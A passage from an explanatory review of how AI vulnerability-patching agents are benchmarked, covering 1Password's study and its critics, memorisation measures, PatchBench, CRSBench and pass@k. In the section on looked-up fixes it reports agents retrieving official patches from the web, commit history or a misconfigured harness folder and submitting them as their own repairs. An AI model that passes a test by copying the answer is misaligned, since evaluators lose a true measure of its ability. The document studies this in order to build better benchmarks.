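| No suggested direction for the fix | 24.7% | Yamashita |
| Wrong information about the cause or the fix | 15% | 1Password |
| A plausible but wrong fix | 7.4% | Yamashita |

Suggesting a plausible but wrong fix was therefore much worse than suggesting none. Yamashita reports that agents sometimes followed the prompt even when results from their own tool calls contradicted it.

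The headline rate depends on how many misleading prompts the team included. At 1Password's two rates, an even split between correct and wrong information would have produced about 23%, while correct information alone produced 31%. The misleading prompts lowered the overall score by about five points, far too little to explain the gap between 26% and 86%.

The effect may be larger on another measure. In *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile blog post on flyingpenguin, Davi Ottenheimer quotes the paper as reporting rates of 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance. The 65.0% is hard to reconcile with 31% unless it covers fewer prompts or uses a looser definition of a fix.

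### Mistakes in the grades

Ottenheimer accuses 1Password of disinformation. The grading problems are real, but the study's authors documented them themselves, so the charge is much stronger than the evidence supports. According to flyingpenguin, the automated grades matched the authors' own review only 65.9% of the time. If the comparison used all five groups, some mismatches would be between two kinds of failure and wouldn't affect the success rate.

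The fix used as the grading standard for Copy Fail was itself wrong, as was the 2016 plexus-utils patch. The kernel maintainers' first fix contained an off-by-one error (a value one too high or too low), which they corrected in the next commit. The graders received only the first fix. Of 783 Copy Fail patches, 248 repeated the error, and the graders caught it in 24 of those.

The graders also misjudged many patches for a Chrome flaw in which the code used memory that had already been freed. Around 40% of the patches with the right overall design only moved this mistake into a callback, a function that runs later, and the graders accepted many of these patches as full successes.

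Both mistakes make the models look better than they were. The graders missed an error in 224 Copy Fail patches, but even if they passed all 224, correcting this would lower the 26.0% by at most 3.7 points. Resolving the other disagreements could raise or lower the figure.

The study also has no human baseline, so it can't show that engineers would have done better. Ottenheimer points out that the official Copy Fail fix and a fix by the maintainers of the web server freenginx were both defective. Two cases are too few to estimate a human success rate, but they are a reason not to assume it would be close to 100%.

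### Trail of Bits' reply

On 15 September 2026, Trail of Bits published a review by Naik, *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. Wheeler summarises its objections in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. Some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix, and some prohibited testing. The study also used only the default reasoning settings, although higher ones were available.

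By the review's own count, 2,634 of 3,067 patches, or 86%, blocked the exploit supplied with the task. This count excludes cases in which the agent appears to have used the official fix. Wheeler adds that, according to the review itself, 86% is far too generous a measure of repair.

The objection about testing is strong if the aim is to find out what these agents can do. An engineer would normally build the program and try the exploit before submitting a patch, so an agent that isn't allowed to has an unusual handicap. The reasoning settings matter less for a study of ordinary use, since many developers keep the defaults, which were medium for ChatGPT 5.5 and high for Opus 4.8. Higher settings might have raised the success rate, but the 86% is not evidence of this, because it comes from changing the check and the set of patches.

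Both security firms had something at stake. 1Password used the study to launch its research lab. Trail of Bits is OpenAI's partner in a programme that finds and fixes flaws in open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects in the programme's first week. Mierczuk and colleagues had used two patches from that programme as a case study in the limits of AI patching.

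The two groups also know each other. In *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) notes that the study's three authors had all come from Trail of Bits, where Hussain also used to work. Hussain sides with the critics and adds that the study claims there is little earlier research but overlooks obvious examples such as AutoPatchBench. The study also describes comments from three industry colleagues as "peer review".

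1Password released all 6,480 patches, including the 400 it had excluded, so outsiders can check the claims of either company for themselves.

### 1Password's revision

1Password updated its paper on 26 October 2026. The revised summary addresses the complaints Trail of Bits raised, without naming Trail of Bits. In it, 1Password defends the default settings, cost limits and incorrect guidance as "plausible developer constraints" but concedes that these choices may have limited what the agents could produce. It identifies stronger verification as the next thing to test.

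The revised summary matches the paper's new title, which limits the claim to "complex, novel vulnerabilities". The correction is fair. Wheeler notes that the original study clearly stated its restriction to complex flaws, but that news reports often left it out. The 26.0% figure did not change. Hoodlet, who presented the study in public, is not an author of the update.

### How 26% and 86% fit together

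| | 1Password's 26.0% | Trail of Bits' 86% |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator | full successes, equivalent to about 1,580 patches | 2,634 patches that blocked the exploit |
| Denominator | 6,080 patches | 3,067 patches |
| Excluded | 400 runs flagged for looking up the official fix | cases that appear to have used the official fix |
| Oracle | grades from two models, averaged | the supplied exploit |
| Prompts | all nine templates, some with wrong information | not specified in Wheeler's summary |

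The difference in denominators alone makes a direct comparison unreliable. Trail of Bits counted about half as many patches, and Wheeler doesn't explain how the review arrived at that number. If the smaller set left out more of the difficult cases, part of the gap in results comes from which patches were counted.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the oracle, the test that decides whether a patch worked. By 1Password's figures, 51.5% of patches left the original flaw open, so 48.5% closed it. Nearly half of the patches that closed it don't count towards the 26.0%, because they damaged something else or introduced a new flaw. Trail of Bits' check would accept these patches if they stopped the exploit. It would also accept a patch that closed the exploit's route but left a neighbouring one open, which Yamashita lists among the agents' typical mistakes.

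If 26% of Trail of Bits' 3,067 patches were full successes, as in the whole study, that would be about 800 patches. The other 1,800 or so that blocked the exploit would then have some defect that the exploit can't reveal. That gap is large but not unusual, since PatchBench's full set of checks also cut the average pass rate nearly in half.

The 86% is useful to someone who needs to stop a known attack today and can replace the patch later. It is also an upper limit on the share of complete fixes among the patches it covers, since a patch that doesn't stop the supplied exploit can't be a complete fix. The 26.0% is closer to what a maintainer needs to know before merging a patch permanently, but it applies to six difficult flaws under default settings, with a mix of good and bad instructions. The 31% is more relevant to someone who has a correct diagnosis.

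Mierczuk and colleagues go further and argue that for complex flaws, AI patches may not be worth the trouble. In a passage that Wheeler quotes, they reason that a reviewer who understands a flaw well enough to judge a patch usually understands it well enough to write one. At a 26% success rate, that reviewer would reject about three patches for each one accepted. The study did not measure reviewing or writing time, so it is unclear whether this takes longer than writing the fix by hand. Generating and automatically validating a patch cost an average of $2.11 with ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8.

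## Fixes that were remembered or looked up

1Password discarded 400 of its 6,480 runs because the agent seemed to have looked up the official fix. Other benchmarks have the same problem, since most use known vulnerabilities that the maintainers have already fixed in the project's public code. A model may have seen the fix in training, and an agent may be able to find it during a run.

Stricter checks don't detect remembered or looked-up fixes, because a copy of the official fix stops the PoC, passes the developer's tests and produces the right output. Although the patch is good, it doesn't show much about how the agent would handle a flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

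The most direct evidence that models have seen the answers comes from benchmarks of ordinary bugs. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) examined six such benchmarks in *BenchChecker* and found more than 85% of their source projects in The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training models. OpenAI reports in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that every leading model it tested could reproduce the human-written fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some tasks.

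### How DiffBLEU compares two patches

Shen and colleagues wanted to know how often agents reproduce the developers' fix for a vulnerability. A plain text comparison would miss many cases. For example, in a SEC-bench task from the image library OpenEXR, Codex added the same bounds check as the developers, in the same place and with the same return value. But it worded the error message differently, added a comment and changed the limit of a loop.

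Their measure, DiffBLEU, gives each pair of patches a score between 0 and 1:

DiffBLEU = 0.3 × BLEU + 0.3 × weighted BLEU + 0.2 × syntax match + 0.2 × data-flow match

- BLEU comes from machine translation. It measures how many of the short sequences of names and symbols in the agent's patch also occur in the developers' patch.
- Weighted BLEU does the same but gives more weight to the programming language's keywords, such as `if` and `return`.
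- The syntax match treats code as a tree, in which an `if` statement, for example, branches into a condition and a body. It is the share of subtrees in the agent's version that also occur in the developers' version.
- The data-flow match follows values from the place where the program sets a variable to the places that depend on it. It is the share of these links in the agent's version that also occur in the developers' version.

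The two BLEU terms compare only the changed lines. The tool first removes comments and replaces numbers and message texts with placeholders. It also keeps added and removed lines separate, so that deleting a check doesn't look like adding one. The other two terms compare only the surrounding code that is relevant to the change.

Shen and colleagues count a patch as memorised if it scores above 0.75. Editing the right function is not enough, because the surrounding code can contribute at most 0.4 and the changed lines must supply more than 0.35 of their possible 0.6.

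To choose the threshold, the team had the model Kimi K2.6 write patches for 100 vulnerabilities, and three security researchers judged which were substantially similar to the developers' fix. The team then tested the threshold on another 100. In this second set, at least two of the three researchers judged every patch above 0.75 to be similar, along with 1.1% of those below it.

### Near copies on SEC-bench

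The team then tested three models on SEC-bench's 300 tasks in two settings. In the first, the model received only the code the developers had changed and the function or structure around it, and could not run anything. In the second, a full agent had the whole project, the PoC and the build tools. The table shows the share of patches that scored above 0.75.

| Model | Local code only | Full agent |
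|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (agent: Codex) | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (agent: Claude Code) | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (agent: OpenHands) | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Average | 11% | 25% |

Near copies of the official fix don't explain the high scores on SEC-bench, even though they make up one patch in four. Codex passed 97.3% of the tasks. If all its near copies passed, it still passed about 96.5% of the remaining tasks. Near copies would matter much more under a stricter check, because a copy of the official fix would usually pass and many other patches would fail.

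### Similar patches without memory

To validate DiffBLEU, researchers judged whether patches were similar, not whether the model had remembered them. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace a patch to the training data, which the companies don't publish.

Some fixes are so short that matching them is very weak evidence that a model remembered them or looked them up. In the astronomy library Astropy, a function filled part of a matrix with the number 1 when it should have copied in another matrix, called `right`. The official fix replaces `1` with `right`. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) shows GPT-5.4 making the same change in a single edit. A programmer who had never seen the fix would probably write the same line.

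In one security example, it is harder to tell whether the models remembered the fix. Garg and Degiovanni (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, gave 14 older models a Java function with an encryption flaw. All 14 reproduced the official two-line fix. This suggests memory, but general knowledge may have been enough, because the fix switches to a widely recommended encryption mode and requires the usual 128-bit authentication tag.

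The jump from 11% to 25% is also ambiguous. Each model has the same memory in both settings, but Shen and colleagues suspect that the extra code an agent sees helps the model recall the fix. An agent can also study how the project handles similar cases, run the PoC and revise its patch, which should bring an independently written patch closer to the developers' version. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know how often engineers who had never seen the fix would score above 0.75, and the study has no such baseline.

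The 25% can also be too low. Wu and colleagues point out that a model may remember how a fix works and still write it differently, especially after an agent has revised the code many times. The figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often memory helped.

Le and colleagues give a reason to doubt that models repair vulnerabilities mostly from memory. If models mostly recalled official fixes, their patches should pass the developer's tests, but a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the PoC in the study failed those tests.

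### Removing the tasks a model has probably seen

Wu and colleagues look for remembered fixes without comparing patches. They first test whether a model has seen a project by giving it the beginnings of rare snippets from the code and counting how often it completes them exactly. Then they check whether the official fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. If both tests are positive, they remove the task and recalculate the score.

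On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of ordinary Python bugs, this lowered scores in relative terms by 42.5% for models from 2023 but by only 5.2% in 2025. The leading 2025 entry, for example, fell from 78.8% to 74.7%.

The effect looked larger on hard tasks, where all of the top ten entries lost at least a fifth of their score. But there are few hard tasks, and one entry that went from solving 14 of 42 to 6 of 25 had only about two fewer successes than its old rate would predict. The remaining tasks may also differ in other ways, since the maintainers later removed or rewrote the fixes for many of them.

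OpenAI is more pessimistic, and concludes from its own tests that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. Wu and colleagues think the benchmark still shows real trends. The two views can be reconciled, because a 5% effect hardly matters for the rise in scores since 2023 but can change the order of two leading models that are a few points apart.

### Answers within the agent's reach

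An agent that can look up a fix doesn't need to remember it. Le and colleagues found three ways this happened with Claude Code and Sonnet 4.5.

In the first case, the agent had web access, which is the default setting. It read the bug description, then immediately went online and retrieved the developers' fix. In its closing message, it cited the page and explained that its patch followed the same approach. The patch passed the PoC check and the developer's test.

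In the second, the bug description mentioned that an older problem had returned. The agent searched the project's history for it, found a commit with the needed change and followed that commit almost line by line.

The third was a mistake in the harness. The harness directed the agent to a folder for build instructions and other details, but the folder also contained the official patch, and the agent had permission to read everything. The agent's edits were identical to that patch. This kind of permission problem affected about 5% of cases in one complete run over the 112 vulnerabilities.

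Searching a project's commit history is good engineering. As Le and colleagues say, a developer whose old bug has come back would want to know how someone fixed it last time. But a benchmark task starts from an old version of the code, and its history can include later commits, among them the official fix, which no developer could have consulted at the time. If an agent finds that commit, the test measures searching and copying instead of repair.

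*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) measures how much access to later commits can raise scores, again on ordinary bugs. The containers for its 300 tasks still held later commits, including the reference fixes, which agents could find through the pull request numbers in the task descriptions. After the team removed these commits, none of eight models scored higher. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Because the losses were unequal, such a leak can change the ranking as well as the scores.

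Six of the 13 benchmarks and datasets that Le and colleagues surveyed, including SEC-bench, keep the full project history. Unless Shen and colleagues removed this history, the agents could search it, but the models that saw only local code could not. Some of the agents' near copies in the DiffBLEU result may therefore be fixes they looked up.

### Moving old flaws into newer code

PatchBench tries to make remembered fixes useless. Shen and colleagues reverse the developers' fix for an old vulnerability to get a change that puts the flaw back. They then search the project's history for the newest version in which this change still works. The project must compile, the PoC must cause the original error, and the developers' fix must stop it.

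The old fix still works at this point, so the team also rewrites the surrounding code without changing its behaviour. A tool renames variables, restructures loops, swaps blocks and operands, and inserts confusing but harmless code. A second tool makes one more change at each place the fix touches, such as moving a condition into a new function. The team repairs by hand anything this breaks.

Near copies, meaning patches that scored above 0.75, almost disappeared on PatchBench. They made up 0.0% of patches from Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.4% from Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and 0.9% from OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

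The new code doesn't fully explain this. PatchBench also includes only fixes outside the sanitizer's call stack, and agents often miss those fixes. About 40% of the patches scored exactly 0 because they changed entirely different code from the reference patch. A fairer test of the method would compare results on the same vulnerabilities before and after the move.

Codex still stopped the original PoC in 97.2% of PatchBench tasks, almost the same share as on SEC-bench. The tasks differ, but the similar result is further evidence that agents don't need to copy the official fix to pass a PoC check.

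Some separate evidence suggests that rewriting code exposes memorized fixes. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) reports that models repair fewer ordinary bugs after such rewrites. The decline correlates with how predictable the original benchmark code is to a model, and high predictability is a common sign that the code was in its training data. Lower scores could also arise because rewritten code is harder to read, particularly if a tool has added confusing parts on purpose.

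The method takes a lot of manual work and excludes vulnerabilities that no longer fit any newer version of the project. The finished tasks are public, so future models may train on them. The team could then repeat the process with other vulnerabilities.

### New flaws and closed environments

The organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had experts write most of the final's 63 vulnerabilities by hand, modelled on past ones. According to the *SoK* study of the competition, a few were real new flaws found during preparation. No model could have seen the official fixes for the handwritten flaws, but this much expert work is expensive. The organisers are releasing the challenges publicly, so each set stays unseen for only a limited time.

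Machine-made flaws take less work to produce. Garg and Degiovanni used flaws made by a model that altered repaired Java code until the old security tests failed again in the same way. In one case, the official fix checked a web address for attempts to leave a permitted folder, and the altered version checked the wrong variable. Of the 15 real flaws, 8 were repaired by at least one of the 14 models, compared with only 10 of the 41 artificial ones. We would expect this gap if the models remembered real fixes. However, 17 of the artificial flaws are variants of two real ones, and no model repaired any of the 17, so the comparison depends heavily on two cases.

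Testing on recent CVEs, like the six that 1Password used, keeps models from remembering the fixes and doesn't require artificial code. But few vulnerabilities are recent enough, and they soon become too old for testing newer models. Using recent CVEs also doesn't stop models from looking up the fixes, as the 400 discarded runs show.

To prevent lookup, a benchmark has to control what the agent can access. Le and colleagues replace the project's history with a single commit, keep the official patch where the agent has no permission to read it, and allow network traffic only to the model. Switching off the web search tool isn't enough, because an agent with a command line can still download pages.

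These restrictions don't stop a model from remembering a fix, and they also remove resources developers normally use. Without a network, an agent can't read online documentation or install a missing package, so it may fail for reasons unrelated to its skill at repair. The harness has to supply whatever the build needs in advance. Deleting the whole commit history removes old fixes that a developer could legitimately have consulted. *Claw-SWE-Bench* is more realistic in this respect because it removes only the commits made after the vulnerable version.

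## Finding the flaw and fixing it as separate scores

Most repair tests start from a flaw that someone has already found. On SEC-bench, for example, the agent receives a bug report, a sanitizer report and a working PoC. An agent that starts with nothing but the source code has three jobs:

- discovering a flaw that nobody has reported
- locating the mistake in the code that causes it
- writing a patch that removes it

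For the mruby flaw CVE-2022-1276, discovery means writing a Ruby program that triggers the crash, and locating the cause means tracing the crash back to the compiler. The patch is then a small change to one comparison. An agent can be good at one of these jobs and poor at another, and a single success rate doesn't show which ones it does well.

Papers also use "end-to-end" for different combinations of these jobs. In *PATCHEVAL* (2025), which PatchEval-Verified later revised, an end-to-end test gives the agent a description of a known vulnerability to locate and fix. In the newer CRSBench, the agent must first discover the vulnerability.

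### End-to-end and conditional rates

When a test includes discovery, there are two ways to score the repairs. The end-to-end rate is the number of vulnerabilities that an agent both found and fixed, divided by all the vulnerabilities in the test. The conditional fix rate divides the same number by the vulnerabilities the agent found. This gives a simple relation:

end-to-end rate = share found × conditional fix rate

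*CRSBench*, a benchmark from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), reports separate rates for finding and fixing flaws. It is part of a framework for running cyber reasoning systems, which find and patch flaws without human help. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) present the framework as a way to keep the systems from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge usable, since the cloud infrastructure they depended on no longer exists. According to OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026), CRSBench combines challenges from that competition with others written by Team Atlanta, the winning team.

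In an end-to-end run, the agent has up to eight hours to find flaws and produce inputs that trigger them. The framework passes these inputs to a fixing stage of up to two hours. Each agent gets three trials, and a flaw counts as solved if at least one trial succeeds. OpenSSF's *CRSBench Results* gives the scores of five agents on 51 flaws from the competition's final.

| Agent | Found | Fixed, of those found | Found and fixed, of all 51 |
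|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 47 (92%) | 42 of 47 (89%) | 82% |
| Opencode with GLM-5.1 | 43 (84%) | 35 of 43 (81%) | 69% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Flash | 31 (61%) | 29 of 31 (94%) | 57% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4-mini | 30 (59%) | 28 of 30 (93%) | 55% |
| Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 | 23 (45%) | 16 of 23 (70%) | 31% |

Gemini 3 Flash has the highest conditional fix rate, but it fixed 13 fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 because it found far fewer. GLM-5.1 ranks fourth by conditional fix rate and second end to end. The end-to-end ranking is identical to the ranking by flaws found. Finding flaws also accounts for most of the cost, at $1.09 to $10.91 per trial, compared with $0.12 to $1.19 for fixing them.

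### The selection effect

The conditional fix rate counts only the flaws an agent has found, so it compares agents on different sets of flaws. If flaws that are easy to find also tend to be easy to fix, an agent that finds only the easy ones will get a high rate. An agent that also finds harder flaws has to fix those too, which lowers its rate even if it is just as good at writing patches.

We can't tell from the published totals whether this happened here. Suppose the 47 flaws found by Opus 4.6 include all 31 found by Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini fixed 29 of those 31, and Opus left five of its 47 unfixed. If Gemini found none of those five, Opus fixed all 31 shared flaws. If Gemini found all five, Opus fixed only 26. Both cases fit the totals, so the fix rates of 94% for Gemini and 89% for Opus don't establish which agent is better at fixing. The gap is also small. Two more failures would have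 lowered Gemini's rate to 87% (27 of 31).

Finding few flaws doesn't guarantee a high conditional rate, though. Haiku 4.5 found the fewest and also fixed the smallest share of them.

The three trials may add to the selection effect. Each end-to-end run tries to find the flaw and then fix it, so a flaw found in all three trials probably got three chances at repair, while a flaw found in only one trial got one.

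A fairer test of fixing gives every agent the same flaws. OpenSSF did this with three agents, each making 912 repair trials. Every patch had to stop several PoCs and pass the project's functionality tests. The agents were nearly equal on this benchmark: Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded in 87.3% of trials, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro in 86.6% and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 in 86.3%. These rates count individual trials, so the 86.3% for Opus isn't directly comparable with its 89% in the end-to-end test, where one success in three trials was enough.

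In some of these trials, the agent also received the commit that had introduced the flaw, which narrows the search for the cause considerably. Success rates were about 88% with the commit and 82 to 86% without it. However, the two settings appear to have used different vulnerabilities, because the trial counts, 206 with the commit and 98 without, add up to the 304 used in the discovery tests. The gap of two to six points may therefore reflect differences between the flaws as well as the extra work of locating them.

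The method used to find flaws can greatly affect which ones a repair benchmark includes. In the discovery tests, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 found 244 of the 304 flaws in at least one of three trials, while the projects' own fuzzers found 80. The fuzzers found six flaws that Claude Code missed, and both methods missed 54. A repair benchmark built only from those fuzzing runs would have left out nearly three quarters of the flaws.

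### Scoring the location

Researchers usually score how well an agent locates a flaw by comparing its edits with the developers' edits. They can require a match on the file, the function or the line. An agent that edits the right file may still be thousands of lines away from the right function.

*MemRepair* (Liu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) counts a location as correct if the agent's patch changes every file that the developers' patch changes. Extra files don't count against the agent, so it can raise its location score by editing more files. But if the developers also changed a header file, an agent that repairs the flaw without changing that file gets no credit for location.

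Shen and colleagues compare functions. When the developers changed something outside any function, such as a data structure or a macro (a named piece of code that the compiler copies into place), the researchers use the functions that refer to the changed item while the PoC is running.

MemRepair is a repair agent that draws on a store of past fixes and repair attempts. Liu and colleagues ran it with DeepSeek-V3.2 on SEC-bench's 200 CVE tasks and scored locating the flaw separately from repairing it.

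| | Fixed | Not fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed all the developers' files | 86 | 34 |
| Missed at least one of them | 30 | 50 |

The agent got the location right in 120 tasks and fixed the flaw in 116, though not always the same ones. About a quarter of its fixes missed at least one of the files the developers changed. Getting the location right by this measure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a passing patch. SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet got the location right in more tasks, 135 of 200, but fixed only 50 of those.

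A fix can be in a different place from the flaw because a bad value often passes through several functions before it does damage, and a check in any of them may stop it. The survey *SoK* by Hu and colleagues gives two examples. In CVE-2024-26889, the program copies text with a function that doesn't limit the length, and the patch replaces that function with a safer one, so the flaw and the fix are in the same place. In CVE-2013-1428, the patch adds a length check in a different place from the unsafe copy.

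Liu and colleagues describe a case from the JavaScript engine njs in which the code that handles promises (placeholders for results that aren't ready yet) produces an invalid object that later crashes the interpreter. The developers stopped the object where it arose, while MemRepair stopped it in the interpreter, just before the program would have used it.

Liu and colleagues call the two patches "behaviorally equivalent", but the tests show only that MemRepair's patch blocks the route they exercise. In their other example, from the image program ImageMagick, MemRepair's patch is clearly incomplete. The developers fixed memory leaks in two files, while MemRepair fixed only the leak that the PoC reached. The 30 fixes in the table include patches like this, so they are a mixture of valid alternatives and partial repairs in unknown proportions.

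### Patches on the crash trace

The crash trace (the sanitizer's call stack) is an obvious place to start looking for a flaw. On SEC-bench, the developers' fix changed code in the trace in 208 of 300 tasks (69%), so it isn't surprising that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol usually patched there too.

The better evidence is that Codex also patched code in the trace, and passed the PoC check, in 64% of the tasks where the developers' fix lay elsewhere. Shen and colleagues conclude that agents often skip locating the cause because they can pass a PoC check by stopping the crash wherever it appears. This is probably right for many of the patches, since such patches often failed PatchBench's stricter checks. But a patch's location doesn't show whether the agent found the cause, because an agent may understand the cause and still choose to add a check near the crash.

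In CRSBench, the distance between the crash and the fix mattered less. Across all repair trials, the success rate was 80.8% when the top line of the crash trace was in a file that the developers' patch didn't change. It was 88.2% when the patch changed the same file, 89.6% for the same function and 85.5% for the exact line. CRSBench doesn't compare the patched program's output with that of a correct version, so some of the patches that passed may fail PatchBench's checks.

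Some agents can trace a crash to a distant cause. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* describes another mruby flaw, in which the compiler replaced a two-byte instruction with a three-byte one after it had set the target of a jump. The jump then landed in the middle of the new instruction, and the virtual machine misread the rest. Codex wrote a tool to translate the instructions into readable form, spotted the one-byte shift and repaired the compiler. Kumushi, the paper's own agent, designed to find root causes, added a check at the crash site instead. Its methods of tracing data and function calls couldn't follow the error from the compiler into the virtual machine.

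### Where the repair fails

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VulnRepairEval*, tried to count how many failures come from missing the flaw and how many from writing a bad patch. Their benchmark has 23 Python CVEs from 2017 to 2024. The model receives the full vulnerable files, with no description of the flaw, and has to return either a diff or a fixed phrase meaning no patch is needed. The harness then runs the original exploit in two containers, one patched and one unpatched, and counts the repair as successful if the exploit fails only in the patched one.

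The best of the 12 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, repaired five of the 23 flaws. Wang and colleagues sorted the results of six reasoning models, which made 138 attempts in total:

| Outcome | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the vulnerable code | 92 | 67% |
| Found it but wrote a faulty patch | 32 | 23% |
| Repaired it | 14 | 10% |

These models found the flaw in 46 attempts (33%) and fixed it in 14 of those 46 (30%). Both results were weak, although Wang and colleagues emphasise the first.

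The models had the right files but no bug report, so they had to find the flaw within a small area of code. The "missed" category includes both flaws that a model didn't notice and flaws that it noticed but dismissed. For example, DeepSeek R1 recognised that one regular expression, a pattern for matching text, could take a very long time to run, which is what an attacker would exploit, but it decided that the risk was minimal and wrote no patch.

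Many faulty patches had sound security logic. The models had to write diffs as plain text, and a missing line number could make a diff unusable. Current agents edit files directly, which mostly removes this problem, so the 2025 numbers are a poor guide to how today's agents fail. They still illustrate why finding a flaw and fixing it need separate scores. When Wang and colleagues ran DeepSeek R1 inside SWE-agent, it no longer classified any of the 23 cases as safe, but its repairs fell from four to one.

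An agent with a crash report has a better starting point and fails differently. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* includes a study of PatchAgent, a repair agent that starts from the sanitizer report and explores the code with search and navigation tools. The researchers ran it ten times on each bug and selected the 24 bugs that it failed to patch in every run. They treated the place the developers had patched as the correct location.

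| What PatchAgent did | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Never found or examined the correct location | 9 |
| Examined the correct line but edited somewhere else | 9 |
| Stayed on the correct line but wrote patches that didn't compile or didn't stop the crash | 6 |

Whether locating the flaw was the main problem depends on what counts as locating it. If the agent only has to look at the right line, it failed for nine of the 24 bugs (38%). If it has to edit that line, it failed for 18 (75%). The difference is nine bugs for which the agent looked at the right line but edited elsewhere, which the paper attributes to irrelevant code accumulating in the model's context. In the spelling checker hunspell, for example, PatchAgent identified the correct place to fix a buffer overflow but patched a nearby line instead. The explanation is plausible, but this part of the study didn't test whether removing the irrelevant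 code would prevent these mistakes. The 24 bugs are also the agent's most persistent failures, so the proportions may not hold for bugs that it sometimes fixes.

Two patches to the same line can differ in quality, but a score based on location would rate them equally. In one libxml2 flaw, the XML library's parser stops after an error and leaves its position marker on a one-byte string. A later line moves the marker back by one, past the start of the string. The agents Codex and Kumushi both patched this line. Codex added checks for whether the parser had stopped, but these leave some routes to the error open. Kumushi limited the backward step so that the marker can never pass the start. Human reviewers, who didn't know which agent had written which patch, judged that only Kumushi's fixed the root cause.

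### Changing what the agent is told

Another way to separate the jobs is to keep the flaws the same and vary the information in the prompt. Gatti Pinheiro (2026), in *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, did this with 20 recent CVEs from 18 Python projects. He calls the benchmark CVE-Bench, a name that an older and unrelated benchmark also uses. Each model worked on each flaw with three different prompts:

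- "Advisory" contains the full published security advisory, which often names the file and function.
- "Diagnose" says what an attacker can do but not where the flaw is.
- "Locate" names the file and function but gives only a hint of what is wrong.

The name "locate" is confusing, because this prompt gives the location away and the agent has to recognise the flaw.

The agents had at most 20 turns to read, search and edit files and run the project's tests. A repair counted if it passed a hidden security test and didn't break the existing tests. Many of the official fixes came without tests, so Gatti Pinheiro had Claude Sonnet write the security tests and checked that each one failed on the vulnerable version and passed on the fixed one.

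| Model | Advisory | Diagnose | Locate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 10 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Laguna M.1 | 9 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Laguna XS.2 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| All five models | 49 of 100 | 39 of 100 | 36 of 100 |

All five models solved fewer tasks with the "locate" prompt than with the full advisory, so being given the exact function didn't make up for losing the description of the flaw. The totals for "diagnose" and "locate" are too close to show which kind of missing information reduces success more, and which prompt scored lower varies by model.

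Records of individual runs show that a model can find the right file and still fail to fix the flaw. In one task, the login code for a service called Auth0 accepted unverified email addresses. GPT-5.5 opened the right file on its third turn but concluded that the missing check belonged in a more general file, which it read four times. Later it searched the project for `email_verified` and found nothing, because that check was what it needed to add. It ran out of turns without making an edit.

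GPT-5.4-mini got further with a flaw in JupyterHub, a server for shared notebooks. It found the right file, even though the "diagnose" prompt didn't name it, and correctly identified that a rule against forged requests had exemptions that were too broad. It then removed the wrong exemption. The patch passed every existing test but didn't fix the flaw.

Gatti Pinheiro first published lower scores because five of the security tests rejected valid fixes that differed from the official ones. Correcting the tests raised each model's overall solve rate by 3 to 7 points, which is as large as some of the differences between prompts. Each model also had only one run per task and prompt, so chance results in a few runs could reverse the order of "diagnose" and "locate".

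## Counting attempts

More runs per task would make results like Gatti Pinheiro's less dependent on chance. But an "attempt" can be an independent run, a submission within a run or a single step, depending on the benchmark, so two tests that both allow "up to three attempts" can measure quite different abilities.

### What each count tells a user

| Count | What a user learns from it |
|---|---|
| Runs | How reliably the agent fixes the flaw |
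| Submissions | How many patches someone has to check |
| Steps | How much the work costs |

A final score that allows corrections can hide how often a model needed them. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) compares models on building software and gives them credit for fixing their mistakes. Average scores for groups of models were less than a point apart, but the share of Docker containers that worked on the first try rose from 19% to 75% between two generations of models. Someone using the older generation would have had to step in far more often to reach nearly the same score.

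### At least one success in k runs

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent runs succeeds. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of fixing a certain vulnerability in one run, and so a 60% chance of failing. Three independent runs all fail with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, which gives:

pass@3 = 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4%

For any chance p, the formula is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice nobody knows p, so researchers run the agent n times and count the successes, c. The standard estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's first Codex model:

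pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

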